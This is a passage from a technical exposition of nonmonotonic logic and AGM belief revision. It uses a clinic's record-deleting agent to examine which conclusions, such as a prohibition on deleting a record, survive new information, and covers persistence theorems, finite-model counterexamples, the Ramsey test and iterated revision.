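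One remedy is to store each conclusion together with the consistency conditions used to derive it, as in the cumulative version of default logic that Brewka and colleagues describe. The clinic's entry would then be "logged, on condition that the file is not exempt", and no one could use it to derive that the file is exempt. A simpler remedy is to mark the entries that an agent derived itself and leave them out whenever it recomputes its conclusions.

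Such marks are useful even in a cumulative program, because cumulativity guarantees only that storing a derived conclusion leaves the other conclusions unchanged at that time. Suppose the agent stores forbidden(r1) in the clinic's original program. Its other conclusions stay the same. But if the agent later learns duplicate(r1), the prohibition stays in force, because it is now a fact and no longer depends on the absence of an exemption. The clinic keeps a duplicate it could have deleted, which does little harm.

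Storing a permission is more dangerous. In the version of the program that treats uncorrected copies as duplicates, the agent can derive exempt(r1) from copyOf(r1, r7) and store it. If the agent later learns that a doctor has corrected r1, the prohibition on deleting r1 would normally return, but because exempt(r1) is stored as a fact, the agent is still allowed to delete the corrected record.

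## Which conclusions survive every possible addition

Cautious monotony does not guarantee that an agent's conclusions survive the addition of facts it could not already derive. Engelfriet studied which conclusions of preferential entailment survive any addition, and which additions never remove a conclusion. The results are discouraging for a prohibition that rests on the absence of an exemption.

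### Persistence up and down the order

A preferential logic has a partial order on its models. A model n lies below a model m if n is preferred to m, and n ≤ m means that n lies below m or is m itself. A model of α is minimal if no other model of α lies below it. As before, α |∼ β means that β is true in every minimal model of α, and α ⊨ β means that β is true in every model of α, as in classical logic.

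The clinic's knowledge base needs some trimming to fit. Engelfriet's version of circumscription minimises one predicate and holds all others fixed, and r1 loses its protection if forbidden stays fixed. So leave out the prohibition rule and look only at what it depends on, the absence of an exemption. Let α be

record(r1) ∧ ∀x (duplicate(x) → exempt(x))

and minimise exempt and duplicate together, with record fixed. Minimising several predicates at once is known as parallel circumscription. Engelfriet's general arguments use only the order on the models, so they still apply. The change of formalism is also harmless, since, as *Representing First-Order Causal Theories by Logic Programs* (2011) points out, the answer sets of a program without negation are exactly its minimal models.

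If r1 is the only object, α has three models:

- m1, where r1 is neither exempt nor a duplicate
- m2, where r1 is exempt but not a duplicate
- m3, where r1 is exempt and a duplicate

They form a chain, m1 ≤ m2 ≤ m3, and only m1 is minimal. Therefore α |∼ ¬exempt(r1).

A formula is upward persistent if, whenever it is true in a model, it is also true in every model above that one. It is downward persistent if, whenever it is true in a model, it is also true in every model below that one. In the clinic's chain, exempt(r1) is upward persistent and ¬exempt(r1) is downward persistent. A formula is upward persistent exactly when its negation is downward persistent. Many formulas are neither, such as "r1 is exempt but not a duplicate", which is true only in m2.

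Engelfriet then defines two classes by what happens to conclusions:

- A formula φ respects monotonicity if adding it never removes a conclusion. For all α and β, if α |∼ β, then α ∧ φ |∼ β.
- A formula β is conservative if no addition removes it once it follows. For all α and φ, if α |∼ β, then α ∧ φ |∼ β.

### From persistence to survival

Downward persistent formulas respect monotonicity (Engelfriet's Proposition 14). Suppose that α |∼ β and that φ is downward persistent, and let m be any minimal model of α ∧ φ. If m were not a minimal model of α, some model n of α would lie below it. Since φ is true in m and downward persistent, it would also be true in n. Then n would be a model of α ∧ φ below m, which contradicts the minimality of m. So m is a minimal model of α, and β is true in m because α |∼ β.

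Upward persistent formulas are conservative if the logic is smooth, which is the same condition that guarantees cautious monotony (Proposition 29). Suppose that α |∼ β and that β is upward persistent, and again take a minimal model m of α ∧ φ. Since m is a model of α, smoothness implies that α has a minimal model n with n ≤ m. Then β is true in n because α |∼ β, and upward persistence makes it true in m as well.

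By the first result, adding ¬exempt(r1) removes none of the clinic's conclusions. Registering a new record r2 doesn't remove any either, because record(r2) mentions neither minimised predicate and keeps the same truth value throughout any chain. Adding integrity constraints to an answer set program also preserves its conclusions, because they only eliminate answer sets. According to *First-Order Stable Model Semantics with Intensional Functions* (2023), the same is true of every formula that is negative on the defined predicates.

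To prove the converses, Engelfriet needs a language that can describe the order. A logic has expressibility of preference if, for every model m, some formula U(m) is true in m and all models above m, and in no others. In the clinic example, U(m2) is record(r1) ∧ exempt(r1). In such a logic, only downward persistent formulas respect monotonicity (Theorem 22), and only upward persistent formulas are conservative (Proposition 30).

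For Proposition 30, suppose β is not upward persistent. Then there are models n ≤ m with β true in n and false in m. The premise U(n) has n as its only minimal model, so β follows. Adding U(m) makes m the only minimal model, so β no longer follows. For Theorem 22, suppose instead that φ is true in m and false in n below it. The premise U(n) ∧ (φ → U(m)) has n as its only minimal model, so ¬φ follows until φ is added.

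### What the clinic's own premises guarantee

A conservative formula is safe whatever the premises were, which is more than the clinic's engineer needs. The engineer has one knowledge base, and a conclusion that other premises would lose might still be safe there. Engelfriet's Proposition 36 settles this case. If the logic has expressibility of preference, then

α ∧ φ |∼ β for every φ if and only if α ⊨ β.

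The conclusions that survive every addition are thus exactly the classical consequences of the premises.

One half of the proof follows from the monotonicity of classical logic, since minimal models are models. For the other half, suppose that α does not classically entail β. Then β is false in some model m of α, which need not be minimal. After U(m) is added, every model of α ∧ U(m) is either m or lies above it, so m is the only minimal model, and β is false in m.

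In the clinic's example, ¬exempt(r1) is true in m1 but false in m2 and m3, so α does not classically entail it. The proof also gives two additions that cancel it. Given α, adding U(m2) is equivalent to adding exempt(r1), and adding U(m3) is equivalent to adding duplicate(r1). Only statements true in all three models survive every addition, such as that r1 is a record and that duplicates are exempt. The prohibition on deleting r1 is not among them, because it also depends on ¬exempt(r1).

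Proposition 36 implies that each conclusion beyond those of classical logic has some addition that cancels it. Better wording of the exception would not prevent this. A different preference order may change which addition cancels the conclusion, but one still will as long as the language can express the order.

Requiring a conclusion to survive every φ may be too strong, because φ can be a sentence that describes an entire situation, which an agent may never be in a position to learn. *Restricted Monotonicity* (Lifschitz 1993) accordingly treats survival under a chosen set of additions as a separate property. This does little to help the clinic, because the plain fact duplicate(r1) cancels ¬exempt(r1), and a record-keeping agent can easily learn that fact.

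Holding the premises fixed is more useful for finding harmless additions. If there are finitely many models and a formula can single out each one, φ removes no conclusion of α exactly when every minimal model of α ∧ φ is also a minimal model of α. For example, "if r1 is exempt, it is a duplicate" is true in m3 but false in m2, so it is not downward persistent, and adding it to some other knowledge base could remove a conclusion. Adding it to the clinic's premises excludes only m2, so m1 is still the only minimal model and the conclusions do not change. Engelfriet found no simple criterion that covers all such cases.

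### Recognising persistent formulas by their form

Nobody can compare the truth of a formula in every pair of models, but its form is often enough to show that it is persistent. Engelfriet identifies such forms for several logics:

| Logic | What it minimises | Survives once concluded | Harmless to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumscription of a predicate P | The things that satisfy P | Formulas positive in P: "some X-ray is exempt" | Formulas negative in P: "no X-ray is exempt" |
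| Domain circumscription | The objects that exist | Existential formulas: "some record is archived" | Universal formulas: "every record is archived" |
| Ground S5 | What the agent knows | Statements of knowledge: "the agent knows that r1 is a duplicate" | Statements of ignorance: "for all the agent knows, r1 is an original" |

The entries for circumscription assume finite models. In the examples, P stands for exempt. A formula is positive in P if every occurrence of P lies under an even number of negations, and negative if the number is always odd. The left side of an implication counts as one negation. An existential formula is "there are x₁, …, xₙ such that" followed by a formula without quantifiers, and a universal formula begins with "for all x₁, …, xₙ" instead.

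Domain circumscription prefers models with fewer objects, so it can represent an agent that assumes it has heard of every record. Suppose the premise is that there is a record the agent must not delete. The minimal models contain only that record, so it follows that the agent must not delete any record. If the agent then learns that there are at least two records, some minimal models have a second record that the agent may delete, and the general prohibition no longer follows. A universal safety property can stop following when the agent learns of new objects, unless the premises entail it classically.

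Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses proposed Ground S5 in 1985 to formalise statements of the form "I only know p". A model is a set of situations the agent considers possible. Kp means p is true in all of them, and Mp means p is true in at least one. Models with more situations are preferred because the agent knows less in them. If all the agent knows is record(r1), the preferred model contains every situation in which r1 is a record. r1 is not a duplicate in some of them, so ¬K duplicate(r1) follows. Learning duplicate(r1) removes this conclusion. It cannot remove K record(r1), because the remaining situations all come from the original set, and r1 is a record in every situation in that set.

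The clinic's default negation resembles ¬K exempt(r1), which means that the agent does not know of an exemption. This is a statement of ignorance, so it is not conservative. K ¬exempt(r1), which means that the agent knows no exemption applies, is conservative. If the clinic's prohibition required this knowledge, the rule would be far more durable, but it would protect r1 only after somebody had checked for an exemption.

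Adding a statement about what an agent doesn't know can still be informative. Suppose an auditor knows only that the agent knows which of two scans is the original. The auditor then learns that the agent considers it possible that the first scan is not the original. The auditor keeps every earlier conclusion and can now also conclude that the agent knows the second scan is the original.

Research on public announcements found a similar pattern without minimal models. A public announcement eliminates the situations in which it is false. *Positive Announcements* (2018) presents a result, going back to Johan van Benthem, that formulas expressing knowledge but no ignorance stay true after every announcement. *Belief Contraction in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2026) considers the reverse operation, a hedged announcement that something might be true, which can bring back eliminated situations. In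 that setting, the formulas that always survive are those about what an agent considers possible.

### Lyndon's theorem, the Łoś–Tarski theorem and finite models

A formula that is positive in P stays true when more things satisfy P, and an existential formula stays true when new objects appear. The converses are harder to prove, and both are theorems of classical logic. Lyndon proved in 1959 that if enlarging P never makes a first-order formula false, the formula is equivalent to one that is positive in P. By the Łoś–Tarski theorem, which *A Generalization of the Łoś-Tarski Preservation Theorem* (2018) dates to 1954–55, a first-order sentence that stays true when objects are removed is equivalent to a universal one, and a sentence that stays true when objects are added is equivalent to an existential one.

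In finite circumscription, the conservative formulas are exactly the upward persistent ones, which include all positive formulas (for a predicate) or all existential formulas (for the domain). Engelfriet uses the two theorems above to claim that every conservative formula is equivalent to a positive or existential one, respectively. This is too strong, because finite circumscription admits only finite models, and both theorems fail when restricted to finite models.

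Dawar and Sankaran (2020), in *Extension Preservation in the Finite and Prefix Classes of First Order Logic*, give a counterexample for the domain, essentially one that Tait found in 1959. It can be put in terms of a log whose entries have an order. Links connect some entries, and an auditor has marked some pairs. The sentence is true if at least one of these conditions holds:

1. The order is faulty.
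2. Some link joins two entries that are not neighbours.
3. Some marked pair has an unbroken run of links from its first entry to its last.

Suppose the third condition holds in a finite log, and someone adds entries without changing the order. If no new entry falls within the marked stretch, the run remains unbroken. If one does, the link that joined the entries on either side now skips it, so the second condition holds. The sentence therefore remains true in every extension of a finite log, but no existential sentence is equivalent to it on finite structures. Dawar and Sankaran also show that allowing any fixed number of alternations between "for all" and "there is" would still leave out some such sentences.

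Lyndon's theorem took longer to refute for finite structures. Ajtai and Gurevich did so in 1987, with a very difficult proof in *Monotone Versus Positive*. Kuperberg (2022) gave a simpler proof in *Positive First-order Logic on Words and Graphs* and showed that the theorem also fails on finite graphs. There is a first-order property of finite graphs that adding edges never destroys, although every first-order formula for it negates the edge predicate somewhere.

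The syntactic test is still safe despite these counterexamples, because every formula that passes is conservative. It only misses some other conservative formulas. The counterexamples also do not affect a clinic with a fixed list of records. There, an engineer can replace each quantified formula with a finite combination of statements about named records, which is a formula of propositional logic. *Monotonicity versus positivity in modal logics* (2026) notes that every monotone formula in propositional logic is equivalent to a positive one.

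### Endless descent and unbounded time

If models can be infinite, the equivalence between persistence and survival also fails. Engelfriet's Proposition 35 shows that upward persistent formulas need not be conservative. The example, restated in terms of days, uses a calendar with no first or last day. At least one day is exempt, and so is every day that follows an exempt one. Any set of exempt days that meets these conditions contains a smaller set that also meets them, so no model is minimal and even a contradiction follows, as in Lehmann and Magidor's endless chain. A contradiction is upward persistent because it is never true. If we add that the day before an exempt day is also exempt, then on a calendar like the integers every day is exempt. That model is minimal, so the contradiction no longer follows.

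Proposition 24 gives a formula that respects monotonicity in domain circumscription but is not downward persistent. The formula describes a dense order without endpoints, like that of the rational numbers. It has no minimal model and settles the truth of every other sentence about the order, so adding it to any premise leaves no minimal models. All earlier conclusions therefore still hold vacuously. Engelfriet left open whether such a formula exists for predicate circumscription.

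A knowledge base with finitely many records avoids both cases. Time causes more trouble, because even an agent with a small vocabulary may run indefinitely. Engelfriet's minimal temporal epistemic logic extends Ground S5 to moments 0, 1, 2 and so on. The agent's knowledge of basic facts never shrinks, and the preferred models are those in which it knows as little as possible at every moment. The statement "the agent will at some time know p" has no minimal model, because the agent would always know less if it learned p one moment later. With no minimal models to check, the statement vacuously entails "the agent will at some time know q". Adding the statement "the agent knows p now" produces a minimal model in which the agent never learns q, so the earlier conclusion no longer follows.

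This leaves almost no conservative formulas. If the language has infinitely many basic statements, only logically valid formulas are conservative. With finitely many, a few others are too, such as the formula meaning that the agent will eventually know something that is not a tautology.

Default logic runs into the same difficulty. Engelfriet and Jan Treur translated it into this temporal logic so that a sceptical consequence p becomes "the agent will at some time know p". The clinic's default then means that if the agent knows that r1 is a record and never comes to know that r1 is exempt, it concludes that deleting r1 is forbidden. Adding the fact that r1 is exempt blocks this default, so the conclusion "the agent will at some time know forbidden(r1)" can be lost even though it expresses knowledge and is upward persistent.

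Smoothness fails, again because the agent can learn of the exemption later and later, so Proposition 29 does not apply. In one model, the agent knows from the start that r1 is exempt and never concludes the prohibition. Below it are models in which the agent learns of the exemption at moment 1, at moment 2, and so on, and none of them is minimal. The chain could end only in a model where the agent never learns of the exemption. But the default applies in that model, so the agent comes to know the prohibition. Since the agent does not know the prohibition in the original model, that model is not below the original.

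### Cheap tests and expensive ones

Engelfriet reports that deciding whether a formula is persistent is no easier than recomputing the conclusions. Recomputing them requires deciding preferential entailment, which is undecidable in full circumscription. In Ground S5 and the temporal logic it is complete for the third level of the polynomial hierarchy, well above ordinary consequence there. The proposed remedy is to check only whether a formula has one of the listed forms, which takes polynomial time. This check misses formulas that are equivalent to one of the right form but written differently. For instance, ¬K(q ∨ Kp) is not in the listed form for ignorance, but it is equivalent to ¬Kq ∧ ¬Kp, which means only that the agent knows neither p nor q. Counting the negations enclosing each K catches this case with little extra computation.

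Monotonicity can also be tested exactly without searching for a positive equivalent. Van Benthem, ten Cate and Yang (2026), in *When do modal definability and preservation theorems transfer to the finite?*, use such a test for modal logic, the family to which S5 belongs. The test replaces p throughout φ with "p or q", where q is a new symbol. If φ implies the result, then φ stays true whenever p becomes true in more places, because q can be anything and so covers every way of enlarging p. The formula ¬p fails because it does not imply ¬(p ∨ q). Such tests are decidable for modal formulas but tend to be undecidable for first-order logic. Lyndon's and Łoś–Tarski's theorems also have modal versions that hold on finite structures.

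Kuperberg studied languages of finite strings that a finite automaton can recognise. An algorithm can test directly whether such a language is monotone, even though no algorithm can decide whether a positive first-order formula defines it.

If β is conservative and the logic has expressibility of preference, then α |∼ β exactly when α ⊨ β, so an ordinary theorem prover can check whether β follows from α. This may save a lot of computation. *Minimal Model Reasoning in Description Logics* (2025), which examines languages for defining categories and relations, cites a 2024 result by Di Stefano and Šimkus for one such language, ELIO. Classical satisfiability in ELIO is decidable in exponential time, but basic reasoning with minimal models is undecidable. The equivalence between α |∼ β and α ⊨ β also means that minimal models don't help prove a conservative formula.

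### The cost of a prohibition without exceptions

A prohibition that survives every addition has to follow classically from the knowledge base. The clinic can achieve this by dropping the exception:

∀x (record(x) → forbidden(x))

Together with record(r1), this entails forbidden(r1) whatever else the agent learns, and it covers future records too. It also helps when several copies of the agent run at once. *Keeping CALM* (2019) explains that the output of a monotonic program depends only on which inputs arrive, not on their order, so copies that have received the same facts will agree on what is forbidden.

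The clinic has to keep every duplicate, and it can no longer make an exemption by adding a fact. If a court orders the erasure of r1, somebody has to change or remove the rule. Adding ¬forbidden(r1) would contradict the rule, and in classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction. The prohibition on deleting r1 would still follow, but so would "deleting r1 is not forbidden".

Alternatively, the clinic can keep the exception, read the "not" as classical negation and store ¬exempt(r1) as a premise. It then has to store a separate denial for every record, which default negation makes unnecessary.

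A compromise is to use the rule that has no exceptions only for records the clinic would never want to delete, such as those under a legal hold, and to keep the default for the rest. Only the first group would then have a guarantee that holds whatever information is added. For the others, a designer may still be able to write the rules so that the facts an agent is likely to learn can only withdraw permissions.

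Explicit denials also create a problem that defaults do not. Suppose somebody enters ¬exempt(r1) after a hurried check, and the agent later finds that r1 is a duplicate. Under the default rule, the prohibition would have lapsed. With the explicit denial, the knowledge base becomes inconsistent. The agent then has to give up the denial, the new fact or the rule that exempts duplicates, and classical consequence does not determine which.

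## Revising beliefs when new information conflicts with them

When new information contradicts an agent's beliefs, the agent has to choose what to give up. The standard theory of such choices is AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It grew partly out of Alchourrón and Makinson's earlier work on how legal codes change, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision*.

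AGM is a theory of revision, in which new information corrects beliefs about a world that has stayed the same. If somebody copies r1 tomorrow, the world has changed, and other principles apply.

### Belief sets

AGM represents an agent's beliefs as a belief set K, which contains every sentence that follows from it in classical logic. In symbols, K = Cn(K), where Cn(A) is the set of classical consequences of A. A belief set is infinite, so no agent can store one. Isaac Levi interprets it as everything the agent is committed to believing, including consequences the agent hasn't worked out.

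Here d means "r1 is a duplicate" and f means "deleting r1 is forbidden". The clinic's agent concludes by default that r1 is not a duplicate, so its belief set contains both ¬d and f. The new fact duplicate(r1) contradicts this belief set, although it did not contradict the clinic's program.

AGM has three operations:

- Expansion, K + p, adds p and removes nothing. It equals Cn(K ∪ {p}).
- Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p and enough other sentences that the rest no longer implies p.
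- Revision, K ∗ p, adds p and removes whatever it must to keep the result consistent.

Expanding the clinic's belief set by d would produce a contradiction, so the agent needs revision. The Levi identity builds revision out of the other two operations:

K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

The agent first makes room for p by giving up ¬p, and then adds p.

### The postulates

AGM does not prescribe a single way to revise. It sets conditions that any reasonable way should meet:

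| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K ∗ p = Cn(K ∗ p) | The result is a belief set. |
| Success | p ∈ K ∗ p | The agent believes the new information. |
| Inclusion | K ∗ p ⊆ K + p | Revision adds nothing that expansion would not add. |
| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K ∗ p = K + p | If p is compatible with the agent's beliefs, revision is just expansion. |
| Consistency | If p is consistent, so is K ∗ p | Only a contradictory input produces contradictory beliefs. |
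| Extensionality | If p and q are logically equivalent, K ∗ p = K ∗ q | The wording of the input does not matter. |
| Superexpansion | K ∗ (p ∧ q) ⊆ (K ∗ p) + q | Learning p and q together adds nothing beyond revising by p and then expanding by q. |
| Subexpansion | If ¬q ∉ K ∗ p, then (K ∗ p) + q ⊆ K ∗ (p ∧ q) | If q is compatible with the beliefs revised by p, learning both together loses nothing either. |

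The most disputed postulate for contraction is recovery, by which an agent that removes p and then adds it back regains all its old beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a counterexample. Someone reads that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, learns that the book is a novel, and stops believing that she had any children. If a reliable source then says that she had a child, the reader has no reason to believe again that she had both a son and a daughter. This dispute doesn't affect revision, because Gärdenfors proved that the Levi identity yields the first six revision postulates even if contraction lacks recovery (van Benthem and Smets 2015, *Dynamic Logics of Belief Change*).

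### Choosing the most plausible worlds

The postulates are easier to understand in terms of possible worlds. With only d and f to settle, there are four. Suppose the agent ranks them as follows, from most to least plausible:

- w1: ¬d and f. The record is not a duplicate, and deleting it is forbidden.
- w2: d and ¬f. It is a duplicate, and deleting it is not forbidden.
- w3: d and f. It is a duplicate, but deleting it is still forbidden.
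- w4: ¬d and ¬f. It is not a duplicate, yet deleting it is not forbidden.

The agent believes whatever is true in the most plausible world, so it believes ¬d and f. To revise by p, it finds the most plausible worlds in which p is true and believes whatever is true in all of them. The input d is true in w2 and w3. Since w2 is more plausible, the agent now believes d and ¬f, which negates the prohibition f that it believed before.

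This recipe produces every revision operation the postulates allow. Katsuno and Mendelzon proved this in 1991 for languages with finitely many basic sentences, and Delgrande, Lakemeyer and colleagues state the result in *Belief Revision in a Probabilistic Setting*. An operation satisfies all eight postulates exactly when each belief set K has a ranking of all the worlds, ties allowed, in which the worlds compatible with K come first and the worlds compatible with K ∗ p are the most plausible p-worlds.

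The Levi identity, under which the agent first stops believing ¬d and then adds d, gives the same answer. To stop believing ¬d, the agent must treat some d-world as possible, so it admits the most plausible one, w2, alongside w1. It then believes only what is true in both worlds, namely that deleting r1 is forbidden exactly if r1 is not a duplicate. It therefore loses f before it adds d.

The postulates don't require this outcome. If w3 ranked above w2, the agent would still believe f after learning d. If the two were tied, it would have no opinion about f. All three rankings satisfy all eight postulates, so an engineer who knows only that an agent satisfies them can't tell whether the prohibition survives.

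The engineer also cannot tell from an agent's current beliefs alone how it will revise them. For example, one agent might store ¬d and f as separate entries, while another stores ¬d and "f exactly if ¬d". They have the same belief set, but when each learns d and removes ¬d, the first agent still believes f and the second concludes ¬f. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives an example of the same form about two people's beliefs on a parliamentary vote. AGM accounts for the difference by giving the two agents different rankings.

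A designer can derive a ranking from probabilities using Leitgeb's method, which Delgrande and colleagues describe. The designer finds groups of worlds in which every member is more probable than all the worlds outside the group combined. If w1 to w4 have probabilities of 90%, 7%, 2% and 1%, then w1 qualifies alone, because 90 is more than 10. So do w1 and w2 together, because 7 is more than 3, and w1 to w3, because 2 is more than 1. These nested groups reproduce the ranking above. The agent believes f outright, although its probability is only 92%.

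### What new information can remove

By vacuity, if K does not contain ¬p, then K ∗ p is K + p, which contains all of K. An agent can therefore lose a belief only when new information contradicts something it already believes.

An engineer could use this to decide when to recheck a prohibition, if the agent leaves many questions open. Like rational monotony, it doesn't help with an agent that assumes every basic fact it cannot derive is false.

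No belief except a tautology survives every revision, whatever ranking the agent uses. Suppose b is a belief that is not a tautology. Its negation ¬b is consistent, so K ∗ ¬b is consistent too. By the Success postulate, K ∗ ¬b contains ¬b, so it cannot contain b.

This result is less favorable than Engelfriet's, under which the classical consequences of the premises survive every addition as long as the premises stay in place. Revision can remove premises, including the rule that no record may ever be deleted.

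### Revision as nonmonotonic inference

Makinson and Gärdenfors showed how to translate between belief revision and nonmonotonic inference. Hold K fixed as the agent's background beliefs and define

α |∼ β if and only if β ∈ K ∗ α.

In the clinic's ranking, d |∼ ¬f. When the premise is a tautology, the conclusions are K, which includes f. Learning d removes f, just as learning that Tweety is a penguin removes the conclusion that Tweety flies.

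Under this translation, Success becomes α |∼ α, and Subexpansion yields rational monotony. Anyone persuaded by Stalnaker's example of the three composers must therefore also reject Subexpansion. *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II* proves that a ranked structure yields an AGM revision operation as long as no consistent sentence leads to a contradiction in it.

An agent that reasons nonmonotonically sometimes still needs to revise its beliefs, even though it can withdraw default conclusions without revision. Casini and Meyer explain why in *Belief Change in a Preferential Non-Monotonic Framework*. In their example, vertebrate red blood cells have a nucleus, mammalian red blood cells are vertebrate red blood cells, and mammalian red blood cells have no nucleus. If all three statements are strict, no mammalian red blood cells can exist. An agent that knows they do exist must change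 a statement, but it can weaken "have a nucleus" to "normally have a nucleus" instead of deleting a statement.

The clinic can treat a court order the same way. If its rule forbids deleting any record and a court orders r1 erased, the agent can turn the strict rule into a default. The other records stay protected, but only by that default.

### The Ramsey test

A verifier would like the agent to hold the belief "if r1 turned out to be a duplicate, deleting it would still be forbidden". In 1929 Frank Ramsey suggested how people assess such sentences: they add the "if" part hypothetically to what they know, and see whether the rest follows. Gärdenfors formulated this as the Ramsey test, writing p ⇒ q for "if p, then q":

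(p ⇒ q) ∈ K if and only if q ∈ K ∗ p

In 1986 Peter Gärdenfors proved that the Ramsey test is incompatible with plausible postulates for revision. The test says that p ⇒ q is in a belief set K exactly when q is in K ∗ p, the result of revising K by p. The conflict arises because the test makes revision monotonic. Suppose that K is contained in a larger belief set K′ and that q ∈ K ∗ p. By the test, p ⇒ q is in K, so it is also in K′, and therefore q ∈ K′ ∗ p. If one agent holds all of another's beliefs and more, it must still hold all of the other's beliefs after both learn p.

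This clashes with preservation, the part of Vacuity under which compatible information removes no belief. Suppose the clinic holds three scans and exactly one is the original, but the agent has no idea which. Consider three ways of expanding its beliefs:

- Agent A learns that the original is scan 1 or scan 2.
- Agent B learns that the original is scan 1 or scan 3.
- Agent C learns that the original is scan 1.

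C's information implies both A's and B's, so C believes everything A believes and everything B believes. Now each agent learns that scan 1 is not the original. This is compatible with A's beliefs, so by preservation A still believes "scan 1 or scan 2" and concludes that scan 2 is the original. For the same reason, B concludes that scan 3 is the original. Monotonicity requires C to believe both conclusions, which contradict each other. What C learned was consistent, so C's contradictory beliefs violate Consistency.

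The postulates and the Ramsey test cannot all hold. Van Benthem and Smets describe the usual responses as weakening the postulates or dropping the test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Levi kept the test as a standard for accepting conditionals but left conditionals out of the belief set. C then shares A's factual beliefs without inheriting A's plans for revising them.

Levi's proposal suits verification because an engineer can check d ⇒ f directly from the ranking, where it holds exactly if w3 is more plausible than w2. But the guarantee for compatible information does not cover such conditionals. Agent A accepts "if it isn't scan 1, it's scan 2" but may stop accepting it after learning that the original is scan 1, even though this information contradicts none of A's factual beliefs. An engineer who has verified a conditional prohibition must therefore recheck it even after compatible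 information arrives.

Sentences about the agent's own beliefs cause another problem. "r1 is a duplicate, but the agent does not believe it" may be true when somebody tells it to the agent. The sentence becomes false once the agent accepts that r1 is a duplicate, so an agent aware of its own beliefs won't believe it. Baltag, Fiutek and Smets (2014), in *DDL as an "Internalization" of Dynamic Belief Revision*, conclude that Success can't hold without restriction for such sentences. The agent can believe only that the sentence was true before the revision.

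### Protecting the prohibition

Success also has a more practical fault. Van Benthem and Smets note that it lets the latest input override any amount of earlier experience. A single mistaken entry can therefore make the clinic's agent drop a prohibition that years of records support. Several methods prevent this, but each gives up something different.

Makinson's screened revision (1997) sets aside a core of beliefs that no revision may remove. The agent rejects any input that contradicts the core, and accepts any other input by revising its remaining beliefs around the core. If f is in the core, the agent rejects ¬f. It can still learn d, but it must then move to w3, where r1 is a duplicate and deleting it is still forbidden.

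The designer has to choose the core carefully, because a core meant to protect a prohibition can also prevent the agent from learning a fact. If the core contains both f and the rule that duplicates may be deleted, then d contradicts it, so the agent rejects d and continues to believe that r1 is not a duplicate, however good the evidence.

In credibility-limited revision, the agent revises normally by any sentence in a set of credible sentences and ignores the rest. Leaving ¬f out of this set isn't enough to protect the prohibition, because d would still lead the agent to w2. The designer must exclude every sentence whose most plausible worlds include one where f is false. In the clinic's ranking this rules out d, so the agent again stays wrong about duplicates.

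Entrenchment protects f by changing the ranking, and it keeps Success. Gärdenfors proposed that agents should give up their least entrenched beliefs first. A belief is more entrenched the more useful it is in inquiry and deliberation. After contraction by p, the agent keeps a belief q only if "p or q" is more entrenched than p (unless p is a tautology, which no contraction can remove). To learn d, the clinic's agent must first give up ¬d, so it keeps f only if "¬d or f" is more entrenched than ¬d. "¬d or f" means that if r1 is a duplicate, deleting it is still forbidden. The designer has to make this conditional more entrenched than ¬d, which amounts to ranking w3 above w2.

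A designer can entrench f more thoroughly with radical upgrade, an operation described in *Keep Changing Your Beliefs, Aiming for the Truth* (Baltag and Smets, 2011). It moves all the worlds where f is true above all those where f is false and keeps the order within each group. The clinic's ranking becomes w1, w3, w2, w4. Now, if an input is compatible with f, the most plausible world that satisfies the input is one where f is true, so the agent keeps f. It gives up f only if it learns something that implies ¬f.

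As a result, the clinic loses its exemption for duplicates. Learning that r1 is a duplicate no longer permits the agent to delete it, so somebody has to state the permission explicitly. This seems a reasonable tradeoff for an agent that deletes patient records.

The methods differ most when the protected belief is false. Here f is a belief about what the clinic's rules require, so it is false if, for instance, a court has ordered the erasure of r1 and the rules give way to court orders. If f is in an untouchable core, the agent will reject every correct report that it may delete r1 until a person edits the core. If f is only entrenched, a single report that the agent may delete r1 is enough to overturn f, whether the report is true or false. Entrenchment therefore protects the clinic against information that bears on f indirectly, but not against a false report that contradicts f directly.

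### More than one revision

The postulates constrain single revisions but barely constrain the ranking an agent uses for the next one. Suppose the agent learns d and later learns that the entry was a mistake. AGM allows the agent's ranking after learning d to place w4 above w1. The agent would then respond to the correction by believing that r1 is not a duplicate and that it may delete r1 anyway, so correcting the error would not restore the prohibition.

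Darwiche and Pearl (1997) proposed four further postulates for repeated revision. One of them excludes this case:

If q implies ¬p, then (K ∗ p) ∗ q = K ∗ q.

If the agent revises its beliefs by d and then by ¬d, it ends up with the same beliefs as if it had revised by ¬d alone. The clinic's agent believed ¬d to begin with, so it returns to its original beliefs, including f.

Later information can also weaken an entrenched belief. Suppose the agent ranks the worlds w1, w3, w2, w4 and accepts d by another radical upgrade. The d-worlds move to the top, giving w3, w2, w1, w4. The agent still believes f, but w2 now ranks above w1. If it then learns that d and f are not both true, the most plausible remaining world is w2, where f is false. The agent therefore loses its belief in f, even though f is compatible with the new information, since both hold in w1.

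The agent can avoid this by accepting ordinary information through conservative upgrade, which moves only the most plausible worlds where the input is true to the top. For d, only w3 moves, and the new order is w3, w1, w2, w4. All the f-worlds remain above the others, and the same holds for every later input compatible with f.

Conservative upgrade has its own weakness, because repeating a true statement can make beliefs alternate forever. Baltag and Smets describe a pollster, Charles, who thinks Mary will vote Democrat. He considers it less likely that she won't vote, and least likely that she will vote Republican, which is what she will in fact do. Charles hears a rumour: "Either Mary will vote Republican, or you are wrong about whether she votes Democrat." He accepts it by conservative upgrade and now thinks she won't vote. When he hears it again, he returns to thinking she will vote Democrat,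 and his beliefs keep switching each time the rumour is repeated.

With finitely many worlds, radical upgrades by true information do not have this problem. Baltag and Smets prove that the agent's beliefs about the facts eventually stop changing, although its conditional beliefs may keep changing. Conservative upgrade can loop even on plain facts about records. Suppose r1 is both a duplicate and under a legal hold, but the agent thinks it most plausible that r1 is only a duplicate, next that it is only under a hold, and least plausible that it is both. When told of the hold, the agent believes that r1 is under a hold and not a duplicate. If it is then told that r1 is a duplicate, it returns to its first belief. If the two true reports keep alternating, the agent's beliefs alternate too, and it never concludes that both are true. With radical upgrade, it would conclude this after hearing each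 report once. A clinic that uses conservative upgrade to keep f entrenched therefore accepts that its agent's beliefs about some other facts may never stabilize.

### Beliefs that survive any true information

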